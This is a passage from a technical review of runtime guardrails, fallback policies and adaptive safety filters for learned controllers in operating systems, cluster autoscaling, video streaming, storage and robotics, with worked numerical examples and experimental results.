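| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A cache does better than one that removes items at random |
| Behaviour | The model saves more time than it uses | Running the model takes less time than its predictions save |
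| Behaviour | The system stays fair and responsive | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 ms |

Only the checks on behaviour could detect the autoscaler's move to a slower server. When a check finds a violation, the controller can report it, replace the model with a fallback, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other tasks. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting for gradual changes in the inputs, and replacement for illegal outputs or repeated poor decisions. Most operating systems still contain the older policies that a model supplements, and these can often take over immediately because they keep little history.

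Each guardrail has a trigger, a rule and an action. In the LinnOS example, the trigger is the one-second timer, the rule is the 5% limit on requests that the model wrongly predicted would be fast, and the action sets a variable that turns the model off.

The evidence that average delays fall after the switch is a graph of a single run. Saxena and colleagues don't quantify the improvement, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it typically helps. The 5% limit also may not suit other machines. The researchers acknowledge that some limits depend on hardware, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs.

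Microsoft's *SOL* approaches the same problem differently. It supports learning programs that run outside customers' virtual machines and cannot observe what happens inside them. According to Saxena and colleagues, each program's developer writes functions to check its inputs, outputs and performance and to correct problems. They object that this is a lot of work and ties every check to one learning program, so a check cannot express a property that depends on several programs, such as fair scheduling. But they are promoting guardrails as an alternative, and their single graph does not show that guardrails work better in practice.

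Linux has a built-in system for checking its behaviour as it runs, but *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) notes that this system can respond only by writing a log message or halting the machine. The paper's tool, BPFence, distinguishes points in the kernel where a monitor can block an action from points where it can only observe. A designer has to know which kind of point a filter uses before choosing a response, because a filter that can't block an action can only report it after it has happened.

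### Switching back

Once the fallback has taken over, the controller needs a rule for returning to the task policy. The simplest rule is to return as soon as the alarm stops, but a fallback often stops the alarm without removing its cause. If the autoscaler's fallback adds processors, latency improves and the alarm stops. The task policy then returns, removes the added processors, and sets off the alarm again. Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid switching "chatter" and warn that it can wear out machinery and interrupt other components.

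A common remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter limit for giving control back to the main controller than for taking it away. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the fallback takes over when the instability index reaches 1 and gives back control only when the index falls below 0.1. Another remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. The F-16's filter holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the ground, while other systems wait for a fixed time or for a person to reset them.

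Requiring several bad readings in a row prevents switches caused by chance. Suppose LinnOS predicts that 100 requests will be fast each second, and 4% of them turn out slow, which is within the 5% limit. If requests are independent, about 21% of seconds will be bad, meaning that more than five requests are slow. A guardrail that acted on one bad second would turn off this acceptable model after about five seconds on average. A guardrail that required ten bad seconds in a row would do so about once in 80 days. If the true rate jumped to 20%, nearly every second would be bad, so the second guardrail would act after only about ten seconds. Real storage delays come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures suggest.

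The controller also needs evidence that the task policy would now do well. Saxena and colleagues' published rule turns LinnOS off but has no step that turns it back on. The model could keep running in shadow mode, without acting on its predictions. Under the ordinary policy, requests that the model would have diverted go to the original drive, so the system can check whether each prediction was right. This method cannot test cuts that the autoscaler's fallback refuses, but its operators could try small cuts first.

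Fallback-Safe MPC does not allow a return to normal operation after an input is flagged, because its guarantee covers only the first perception error in a run. That is acceptable for an aircraft that has stopped on a runway, but not for a service that has to run for months.

Several filters on one system can also trigger each other. One might add copies of a service to reduce latency, and another might remove them to save memory. Saxena and colleagues list this kind of oscillation as an unsolved problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

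### Is the fallback safe in the new environment?

All these designs rely on the fallback, but a move can invalidate the fallback as well as the task policy. Suppose copies of the service take three minutes to start at the new site instead of one. The old rule still switches when demand reaches 950. Demand passes 1,000 a minute later, but the new copies are not ready until it reaches 1,100, so the service is overloaded for two minutes. The monitor should have switched at 850. If the bottleneck at the new site is a shared database, adding copies might increase latency by sending it more queries.

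Nesti and colleagues tested their fallback by varying the numerical parameters of the pendulum model by 5% and sampling states on the edge of the recoverable region. The fallback recovered from every sampled state, although they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. These variations were modest, and a change of server can alter performance by far more than 5%.

The fallback may also depend on the component that has failed. A faulty navigation system could lead the F-16's filter to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers therefore prevent the filter from acting when a system it relies on has failed. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the fallback's measurements are always accurate. Operators would have to check that assumption at each new site.

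Some fallbacks do not meet the required standard even in their original environment. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a learned memory manager that must keep page faults, the pauses while a program waits for memory, within 50 ms. They note that these pauses can reach hundreds of milliseconds under existing hand-written policies. If a guardrail turned off the model for exceeding the limit, the policy that replaced it might exceed the limit too.

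A fallback that works for one service may fail when many use it at once. If a software update makes every latency model in a cluster unreliable, every autoscaler may request 20% more processors. If spare capacity is 10% of current use, about half of those requests will go unmet. Operators can test for this before the move by forcing many services onto their fallbacks at the same time during a quiet period and measuring how long they take to recover.

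### Proved guarantees and operational safeguards

In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey methods that use predictions but limit the damage when the predictions are wrong. They separate methods with a proved limit from operational safeguards such as circuit breakers and most fallbacks. They write that "a fallback requires its own proof"; a system does not gain a guarantee by monitoring its costs or keeping a simpler policy ready.

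Their main example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. An autoscaler must similarly choose between keeping an idle processor on and shutting it down, then restarting it when it is needed. One rule is to buy on day 50 if a forecast gives at least 100 days of skiing, and otherwise to wait until day 200. If the forecast is exact, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost. If the forecast is wrong, the skier pays at most 3 times that cost. Ignoring the forecast and buying on day 100 would lower the worst case to 2 times the lowest possible cost.

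The limit of 3 holds for every possible forecast, so a shift in the forecast's accuracy cannot break it. But the rule depends on the prices. If skis cost 300 at a new resort and the skier still buys on day 50, a season that ends that day costs 349 instead of 50, about seven times the minimum. If the cost of trusting the forecast has no limit, choosing at random between a policy that trusts it and a safe one would not help, because half of an unlimited cost is still unlimited.

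By this standard, the LinnOS guardrail is an operational safeguard, because it reacts to a measured error rate but nobody has proved a limit on the delay it allows. Zhao and colleagues put Autopilot, which sets resource limits for jobs, in the same category. Autopilot changes its settings gradually and has performed well in production, but nobody has proved a limit on how badly it can perform. They add that a monitor can limit only harm it can observe and actions it can still reverse.

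Caching has an example of both. LRB is a learned policy that decides which items to remove from a full cache, and on its own it is supported only by test results. A later method, Guard, adds rules that protect some items from removal. In a cache that holds 100 items, LRB with Guard causes on average at most about 12.4 times as many misses as a policy that knows every future request, however bad the predictions are. This limit would still hold on a machine with slower storage and a cache of the same size, but each miss would take longer, and the proof does not limit that delay.

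## Does falling back to a simpler policy work, and what does it cost?

Most fallbacks have no proven limit, so operators have to rely on measurements. A fair test compares the learned controller alone, the fallback alone, and the two combined. If the fallback alone does as well as the combination, the operators could drop the learned controller and its detector. Experiments on video streaming, cluster management and storage provide many of these comparisons.

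### Video streaming

Rotman and colleagues paired Pensieve with BBA, the simple rule based on the player's video reserve. They used six sets of network speeds. Two were recordings from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and the other four were random draws from mathematical distributions. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six in an emulator, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. Each test received the score

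total bitrate − μ × stalled time − total change in bitrate

where μ sets the penalty for stalling.

Pensieve beat BBA on all six matched pairs. It usually lost to BBA on the mismatched pairs, and on some it did worse than picking each quality level at random. When trained on the Belgian recordings or on one of the artificial sets, it lost to BBA in nine of the ten mismatched tests.

The team then used its three detectors to determine when to switch from Pensieve to BBA. One detects novel network speeds, and the other two are based on ensembles of five neural networks. All three improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results on the mismatched pairs. The table compares the three detectors.

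| What the detector measures | Worst result | Average result | Best result | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of network speeds | Highest of the three | Highest | Similar to controllers | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms |
| Disagreement between performance predictions | Middle | Middle | Highest | About 4 hours per network | 4 ms |
| Disagreement between controllers | Lowest | Below random choice | Similar to novelty | About 8 hours per controller | 3 ms |

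The ensemble of controllers had a slightly better median than the others, so its poor average comes from a few very bad results. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five controllers had learned different but equally good strategies. With plenty of video buffered, one might raise the quality at once and another might wait. Such controllers disagree even on familiar networks, so a threshold high enough to allow for their usual disagreement also misses real problems. The performance predictions avoid this problem because all five neural networks predict the results of the same controller.

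On familiar networks, the combined systems scored higher than BBA but lower than Pensieve alone, because ordinary variation sometimes looked unusual and triggered a switch. In their slides on the experiment, *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) call this loss "a necessary cost" and plot its size, but they don't give a number.

The 30 mismatched pairs are less varied than they sound. Only two, Norway to Belgium and the reverse, involve real recordings on both sides. In the artificial sets, each speed is independent of the last, whereas a real connection that is slow now will probably still be slow a second later. The experiment is good evidence that a fallback can work when Pensieve does badly, but weaker evidence about how often Pensieve would need one on real networks.

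### Correcting the controller instead of replacing it

Newer work suggests that protection need not reduce performance on familiar networks. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes ReGuard, a system unrelated to the language-model guard of the same name. ReGuard searches for network conditions in which a controller does much worse than a reference method. The comparison excludes networks so poor that every method fails.

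ReGuard then compares the two methods' decisions and turns the differences into simple rules. For Pensieve, a rule might lower the chosen quality when the video reserve is small and downloads are slow. If no rule applies, Pensieve's decision stays unchanged.

The first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's shortfall in the conditions the search had found, and 75% in randomly generated ones. On normal recordings, the rules also reduced the smaller shortfalls of Pensieve and two other controllers by 19% to 36%. Retraining worked less well and increased Pensieve's shortfall on normal recordings by up to 24%.

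The rules can correct only weaknesses that the search finds, and the search covers only the network conditions that operators include. A novelty detector can react to a condition that nobody thought to include. Operators could use both, with rules for known weaknesses and a fallback for unfamiliar inputs.

### Cluster management

Sinan (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2021) is a learned manager that allocates processors to cloud applications made of many small services. It chooses an allocation using a neural network that predicts latency in the next time step and a set of decision trees that predicts the chance of missing the latency target a few seconds later. On a test social network, Sinan used 59% fewer resources on average than other methods that met the target. Operators who permanently replaced it with a simple rule would lose much of that saving.

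Sinan needs the longer forecast because queues build up and drain slowly. If 1,000 requests arrive each second and the service can handle 900, then 1,000 requests are waiting after ten seconds. Raising capacity to 1,100 clears them at only 100 per second, which takes another ten seconds. If a fallback starts only after latency rises, a queue has already formed and will take time to clear.

Gohil and colleagues ran the social network on seven machines and added 50 users every two minutes. Sinan's training data covered up to 150 users. It missed almost no latency targets in that range, but it missed 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. This was partly because there were more requests, and partly because each request for a timeline returned more posts and took longer as users were added, a relation Sinan had not learned.

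The fallback, AutoScaleOpt, follows Amazon's recommended rules for adding and removing capacity. It adds 10% more capacity when processors are 60% to 70% busy and 30% more when they are busier, and it removes capacity when they are less than 40% busy. It needs no training data, so it has no learned model that a shift could make outdated. A more cautious rule, AutoScaleCons, starts adding capacity when processors are 30% busy, a level at which AutoScaleOpt would still remove it, and removes capacity only when use falls to 10% or less.

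AutoScaleCons had the fewest violations of any method but allocated up to three times as many processors. Every combination of a learned model and AutoScaleOpt had fewer violations than Sinan alone, with similar processor use. A Bayesian neural network reduced violations by 4% to 16%, and distance-weighted conformal prediction reduced them by 2% to 11%. Gohil and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points. They preferred conformal prediction to the distance detector, and the ranking was the same whether the load followed a daily cycle or changed at random.

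The Bayesian network improved detection but also replaced Sinan's own model, so its result does not show how much better detection helped on its own. It was 88% accurate on familiar data, compared with Sinan's 89.2%, and used 760 megabytes of memory and nearly all of a processor's time. The conformal method kept Sinan's model and stored only kilobytes of past records, but its margin does not always widen on unfamiliar inputs.

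The comparison also lacks a trigger that switches at random. If AutoScaleOpt handles heavy loads better than Sinan does, any trigger that switches to AutoScaleOpt more often will reduce violations, even if the trigger cannot detect bad predictions. A random trigger with the same switching rate would show how much of the gain came from detection.

Gohil and colleagues usually set the uncertainty limit at 15%, or about 5 ms, but also tried limits from 5% to 25%. As expected, raising the limit made the system use the fallback less often and miss the latency target more often at unfamiliar loads.

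### A better fallback with the same fast model

In a follow-up experiment in *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues changed the fallback. They trained a decision tree to imitate the Bayesian network. The network takes 31 ms per prediction, so a manager that decides once a second can compare at most 32 possible allocations. The tree takes 0.27 ms and gave the same prediction as the network on 94% of the training data.

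When the tree handed uncertain cases straight to AutoScaleOpt, the system had more violations than the Bayesian version and also used more processors. The team then made the Bayesian network the tree's fallback and kept AutoScaleOpt for cases in which the network was uncertain too. Violations came within 0.5% of the Bayesian version, and processor use was at most 5% higher. The tree made 87% to 96% of the decisions, so the expected time per decision was at most

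0.87 × 0.27 + 0.13 × 31 = 4.27 ms.

The same fast model thus did much better with a stronger fallback. The detector may have contributed less. The tree still made at least 87% of decisions at every load, although most of the loads were beyond the training range. For the simpler version, the team set the distance threshold to flag 10% of training inputs. If the three-level version used the same threshold, the detector flagged at most 13% of inputs even at the heaviest loads, so it missed most of the unfamiliar traffic.

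### Storage

Heimdall is a small neural network that, like LinnOS, sends a request to a second drive when it predicts that the first will be slow. Such delays often occur because a drive has paused to reorganise its data. Gohil and colleagues tested Heimdall on two drives, using three-minute Alibaba, Microsoft and Tencent request records that Heimdall's designers had made more demanding. When a distance detector flagged a request as unfamiliar, the system hedged by sending it to both drives and cancelling the slower copy.

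| Distance | Requests sent to both drives | Cut in average latency | Cut in 99.9th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5.22% | 12% | 56% |
| Mahalanobis | 17.25% | 18% | 57% |

The 99.9th percentile is the latency that only one request in a thousand exceeds. Gohil and colleagues preferred Euclidean distance because it achieved nearly the same latency cut with less than a third of the extra requests. The difference matters most on busy drives. If both drives are at 90% capacity, hedging 5.22% of requests raises the load to about 95%, but hedging 17.25% overloads them at about 106%. Cancelling the slower copies would recover some capacity.

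The other detectors were too slow. A typical request takes about 100 microseconds, and a distance check took about 7. Routing a request with a Bayesian network took 238 microseconds, longer than the request itself. Conformal prediction took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 past records. With only 100 records it was faster, but it flagged 99.84% of requests, so the system would have hedged almost all of them.

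### A second look at the storage result

The cut in latency does not prove that the detector found Heimdall's mistakes. Bogdan (2026), in *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, checked this by comparing each prediction with the request's actual latency. The test covered 57 request records and nine detectors, including rebuilt versions of those Gohil and colleagues used. The detectors' median AUCs for separating wrong predictions from correct ones were between 0.46 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Bogdan used each detector's worst 30-second window out of four, which lowers the figures somewhat, but not enough to hide a useful detector.

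Heimdall's errors came mostly from a bias toward predicting delays. In the median record, it predicted a delay for 52% of reads, but only 30% were slow. Its training labels marked whole periods as slow, including many fast reads within them. The network therefore made errors on familiar inputs, which a detector that looks for unfamiliar ones could not catch. Even a running count of how often recent reads had been slow identified the errors better than such a detector, with a median AUC of 0.60.

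Bogdan also built a table that records how often reads in similar situations have recently been slow. A situation consists of the read's size, the amount of data already waiting, the age of the oldest waiting request, and whether the drive has just been quiet. After each read, the relevant entry *q* changes by the rule

*q* ← *q* + (*r* − *q*) / 64

where *r* is 1 if the read was slow and 0 if it was fast. The table reached a median AUC of 0.68 and took 21 nanoseconds per decision, about as long as Bogdan's version of Euclidean distance. Gohil and colleagues had concluded that distance was the only practical choice at this speed, but the table is as fast and uses the drive's actual results.

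The table did not always beat the other detectors. When Bogdan judged errors by Heimdall's own labels instead of each read's latency, the table's score fell to 0.52, while the best of the other detectors reached 0.62. On two other hedging tasks, the table did worse than a standard detector on one and only slightly better on the other. After Bogdan retrained the same neural network on individual latencies and on the inputs it would receive in use, it predicted slow reads as well as the table did.

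The large cuts in latency did not fully reappear either. On two different drives, the better distance detector cut Heimdall's 99.9th-percentile latency by 3% to 24%, compared with 56% or 57% in the original result. Bogdan could not determine whether the drives, the request records or the training caused the difference. The original result may be correct for the drives it used, but operators should not expect it on others without testing.

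Hedging can improve the slowest requests even when the detector cannot recognise wrong predictions. Large reads behind a queue tend to be slow, and they may also be far from the average training input, so a distance detector could send them to both drives whether or not the model's predictions for them are wrong. In all six tests in the logs published with Heimdall, hedging without a model had a lower 99.9th-percentile latency than Heimdall, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, but a higher average latency. An operator who cares only about the slowest requests and has spare capacity may not need the model.

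### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

A power-grid experiment supports the distinction between novelty and error. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, simulated a learned controller for a local electricity network under changes such as heatwave demand, lost solar power and false sensor readings. The fallback was an optimiser that calculates the cheapest action within the network's limits for the next time step.

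Four standard detectors based on distance or density recognised unfamiliar conditions about as well as an ensemble did, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98. But only the ensemble's score tended to be higher when the controller lost more reward. Its rank correlation with that loss was 0.61, compared with −0.16 to −0.22 for the other four. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated.) The ensemble predicted the controller's future results, while the other detectors measured only how unusual the inputs looked.

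Zhang set the ensemble's threshold using examples of serious harm. The table shows the effect of tolerating more missed cases. The constraint cost measures violations of limits on voltage and power flow, and the excess is relative to a reference controller.

| Tolerated share of missed cases | Episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
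| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Assigning an equally good fallback to a random 61.5% of episodes would remove at most about 61.5% of the excess on average, so the score helped choose the right episodes. Still, the optimiser was used in most episodes. With such a strong fallback, operators should ask whether they need the learned controller for anything besides speed.

### When a detector is worth having

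The value of a detector depends on how often the fallback is the better choice. Let *p* be the share of decisions on which it is better, *b* the average gain from using it there, and *c* the average loss from using it elsewhere. If the detector catches a share *d* of the first group and wrongly flags a share *f* of the second, it improves on the learned controller alone when

*p* × *d* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

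and on the fallback alone when

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *c* > *p* × (1 − *d*) × *b*.

For a detector that catches 80% of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, the best choice is as follows.

| Gain from a correct switch | Learned controller alone | Combination | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the loss from a false alarm | *p* below 11% | *p* from 11% to 82% | *p* above 82% |
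| Ten times that loss | *p* below 1.2% | *p* from 1.2% to 31% | *p* above 31% |

A better fallback increases *b* and reduces *c*, so it is worth using more often. More time for each decision allows a detector with a higher *d* or a lower *f*. When false alarms do little harm, as with hedging on lightly loaded drives, a sensitive detector is worthwhile even if problems are rare.

If the detector does no better than chance, *d* equals *f* and the two conditions contradict each other, so one of the two policies alone is always at least as good as the combination. This calculation assumes fixed costs, which is only roughly true of hedging, because each extra request can slow others down. It also treats decisions as independent, although a bad allocation in one second leaves a queue for the next.

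Operators can estimate *d* and *f* before a move by running both policies on the same recorded or emulated conditions. After the move, *p* may change the most. A detector that was not worth having at the old site, where the fallback was better on 1% of decisions, could be valuable at a new site where the fallback is better on 20%.

### Rare disasters

These experiments measure picture quality, delays and missed performance targets, not rare catastrophes. Even the 99.9th percentile delay doesn't measure how slow the slowest 0.1% of requests are, so it would hardly change if one request in 10,000 took a full minute.

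The cluster tests were also short. A 16-minute run with one decision per second contains 960 decisions. Even if all were independent and none led to a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate would be about 0.3% per decision, or roughly 11 an hour. Engineers who want to use a fallback to prevent injuries or data loss need either a proof or tests that deliberately create dangerous situations.

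## Can a filter reset its own threshold while running?

A fallback protects the system when the filter's threshold is unreliable, but it does not change the threshold. A filter that can measure its own errors can correct the threshold by widening its margin after a miss and narrowing it while its predictions remain accurate. It does not need to identify what has changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

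Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the basic method. Split conformal prediction uses one tolerated error rate, α, to choose a margin from past errors. Adaptive conformal inference keeps α as its target but chooses the margin with a working rate, αₜ, which changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest outcome exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the learning rate. If both α and γ are 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0475 and a success raises it by 0.0025. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes, and the working rate stays level only if one step in 20 is a miss.

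Suppose the autoscaler uses these settings when it moves to the slower server. Its model predicts the latency after each action, including no change, so every step produces a prediction error. The filter keeps the latest 99 errors. The largest one stored at the time of the move is 22 ms, and every new error after it is about 40 ms.

| Step | Working rate | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 15 ms (fifth-largest error) | Miss |
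| 2 | 0.0025 | Infinite | Covered |
| 3 | 0.005 | Infinite | Covered |
| 4 | 0.0075 | Infinite | Covered |
| 5 | 0.01 | About 40 ms (largest error) | Probably covered |

A working rate below 0.01 requires more than 99 past errors, so for three steps the margin is infinite and the filter blocks every cut. By step 5 the list contains four errors from the new server, and the largest of them sets the margin. A filter that kept the latest 99 errors but never changed its 5% rate would have missed at least five times in a row, because its margin is always the fifth-largest error.

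If the filter instead keeps using the 99 old errors, its largest finite margin is 22 ms, which is never enough. It misses again at step 5, the working rate drops to −0.0375, and the margin is infinite for the next 19 steps. It misses again at step 25, and the cycle repeats. The filter misses exactly one step in 20, as intended, but it blocks every cut on the other 19 and uses too small a margin on the twentieth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) warns that a correct long-run average does not rule out such empty solutions. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly re-estimating the model and the list of errors from recent data.

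### What a long-run average allows

The method comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the margin is infinite, so there can be no miss and the rate has to rise. If it goes above one, every step counts as a miss and the rate has to fall. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step moves it by γ times the gap between the target and the observed error, so the limit on its movement also limits the total gap. After *T* steps,

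|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ).

If the starting rate and the learning rate are both 0.05, the bound after *T* steps is 20/*T*. The average error is therefore guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the target after 100 steps and within 0.02 after 1,000. With the learning rate of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, guaranteeing an average error within 0.02 of the target takes about 9,550 steps.

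The bound covers deviations in both directions. From a starting rate of 0.05, the working rate can fall by at most 0.1, so the filter can make at most two more misses than the target allows, however long it runs. A shift that follows a long quiet period is more dangerous. If the filter uses a fixed list of errors and goes 180 steps without a miss, the working rate climbs from 0.05 to 0.5 and the margin shrinks to about the median error. The filter could then miss 11 times in a row before its margin became infinite. Those misses would hardly affect an average over thousands of steps.

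Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90%. They highlighted four stocks for which a fixed rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept coverage within random variation of 90% on these four, and it also performed well on the other stocks. However, they measured coverage over two-year windows of 500 trading days, in which 20 consecutive misses would lower coverage by only four percentage points.

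Coverage swung much more widely with absolute errors than with errors measured relative to the predicted volatility. An autoscaler whose errors grow with load might likewise do better with errors measured as a percentage of predicted latency.

With a constant learning rate, the margin moves after every step, so it is often slightly too wide or too narrow even when the data are stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a method can keep the average error within roughly 1/√*T* of the target on any data and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, on stable data. They also prove that any bound that shrinks faster, such as the 20/*T* above, forces extra fluctuation. A learning rate that decreases over time reduces the fluctuation but slows the response to a later shift. If it decreases as 1/√*t*, each correction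 after 10,000 steps is a hundredth of its original size, so operators would need to reset the learning rate before a planned move.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), applies the method to a filter whose neural network predicts the safety value of each proposed action. The true value depends on the whole future, which the filter cannot check, so one step later it computes a substitute from the network's assessment of the new state and the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the prediction was 3.0 and the substitute is 1.8, the filter counts an error of 1.2, while any underestimate counts as zero.

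The filter keeps a list of these overestimates and uses the working rate to choose a high quantile of them, *q*, as its margin. It accepts the task policy's action if

predicted value ≥ *q* + 0.98ε + 0.02*l*

where ε is a small fixed safety threshold and *l* is the current distance to the nearest obstacle. (The weights come from discounting future values during training.) Otherwise, the learned safe policy takes over. Suppose ε is 0.1 and *l* is 5, so the last two terms add up to about 0.2. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1 would accept an action with a predicted value of 1.5. If recent overestimates have raised *q* to 2, the adaptive threshold is 2.2 and the filter hands over control.

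Huriot and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The task policy ignored the obstacles. In some tests, they randomly varied the car's speed, steering or both, although they had trained the network without such disturbances. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
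|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. The adaptive filter used the fallback for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed one. The improvement was smallest when both speed and steering varied, and with 16 runs, a difference of one step could be due to chance.

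The second test, CarGoal, was harder. The car had to use images to steer around fixed and movable obstacles, and the network's safety values were often wrong. The network was trained on data from the task policy, but a filtered car visits different states, so the filter itself caused part of the shift. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps using the fallback | Goals reached |
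|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target error | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, 40% | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, 30% | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filters used the fallback about as often as the fixed one but had far fewer unsafe steps, so they seem to have intervened at better moments. But the comparison includes only one fixed threshold, 0.01, which Huriot and colleagues chose as the best balance between safety and goals. A higher fixed threshold might have prevented some of the same unsafe steps. The car also reached roughly four fifths fewer goals with any of the filters than without one.

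### What Adaptive Conformal Filtering guarantees

In both tests, a step counted as unsafe if the learned safety value was too low, not if the car hit something, so the same network was used to run the filters and to evaluate them. If it failed to recognise a new kind of obstacle, the prediction and the update could both be too high by the same amount. In that case, the measured overestimate would be zero and the margin would not widen. The update can't exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle, so an accurate distance reading would eventually reveal the error, but perhaps only when the car was too close to stop.

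The guarantee also limits the error rate only across all steps, including those under the fallback, so the rate can exceed the target while the task policy is in control. With a 20% target, the filter's lower bound on the next safety value can be wrong on about 200 of 1,000 steps in the long run. In CarGoal, the task policy controlled about 576 steps per run at that target. If all 200 errors fell on those steps, the bound would be wrong for 35% of the task policy's actions. The test result was much better, with 36 unsafe steps, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

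Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft safety guarantee". It depends on the assumption that errors in the learned value correlate with changes in real safety. They also don't certify the learned safe policy, which comes from the same network. If a move to a new environment has made that policy unsafe, handing control to it sooner may not help.

### Widening the margin without labels

Adaptive conformal inference responds only after it has measured an error. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) instead widens the margin as soon as an input looks unfamiliar, without needing the correct answer. In their system, a neural network estimates an obstacle's distance and direction from a laser scan or camera image, and the filter allows for a certain error in that estimate.

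The filter uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe. It changes the task policy's command as little as possible while limiting how fast *h* can fall, and this limit becomes stricter as *h* approaches zero. A larger assumed perception error makes the limit stricter still. To set that error, the designers divide each perception error in the calibration data by the uncertainty score for the same input, and keep the largest ratio. When the robot is running,

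assumed error = largest ratio × current uncertainty score.

The filter does this separately for distance and angle and combines the results into one margin. Yun and Azizan tried two uncertainty scores. One is the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and measures how much that network's response to a new input differs from its responses to its training data.

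The filter was tested on a simulated small racing car with a laser scanner. The perception network had been trained on round obstacles with a radius of at most half a metre, but the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each filter was tested in 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for perception error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
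| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The two versions behaved differently because their scores rose by different amounts on the new obstacles. On familiar data, the paper's averages imply nearly equal margins, about 0.18 for SCOD and 0.20 for the ensemble. On the new obstacles, SCOD's score was about 2.5 times as high, which gives a margin of about 0.44. The ensemble's score was often at least ten times as high, which gives a margin of 2 or more, and the car often stopped. The ensemble was the worse filter even though it was slightly better at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

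The filter avoided collisions even though the errors it assumed were often too small. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the assumed error on only 21% of steps, and the true angle on 54%. The safety proof for this kind of filter requires the error to stay within the margin, so the proof can't explain the lack of collisions. Yun and Azizan present their results as empirical and acknowledge that the conformal guarantee fails on unfamiliar data.

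The method also depends on how designers clean the calibration data. A point with almost no uncertainty but a noticeable error gives a huge ratio, so Yun and Azizan discarded points whose uncertainty was more than one standard deviation from the average. When they kept nearly all the points, the car with SCOD reached its goal in 28% of runs, down from 96%.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot whose network had trained on spheres in clear conditions encountered a cube in dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 trials without the adaptive margin and in none with either version of the margin. The robot had no goal to reach, so this test does not measure how much the extra caution would hinder it in reaching one.

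ATOM-CBF would not help the autoscaler on the slower server, because the model's inputs look the same there. Adaptive conformal inference would react after the first miss. ATOM-CBF has the advantage when an input is unfamiliar, because it can react before any harm occurs.

### Late and missing feedback

The original form of adaptive conformal inference needs the outcome of each step before the next one. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study outcomes that arrive a fixed number of steps late. For a delay of ten steps, they divide the steps into ten alternating sequences, each with its own working rate. The bound on the average error then grows in proportion to the delay. In the autoscaler example, a ten-step delay raises the bound after 1,000 steps from 0.02 to 0.2.

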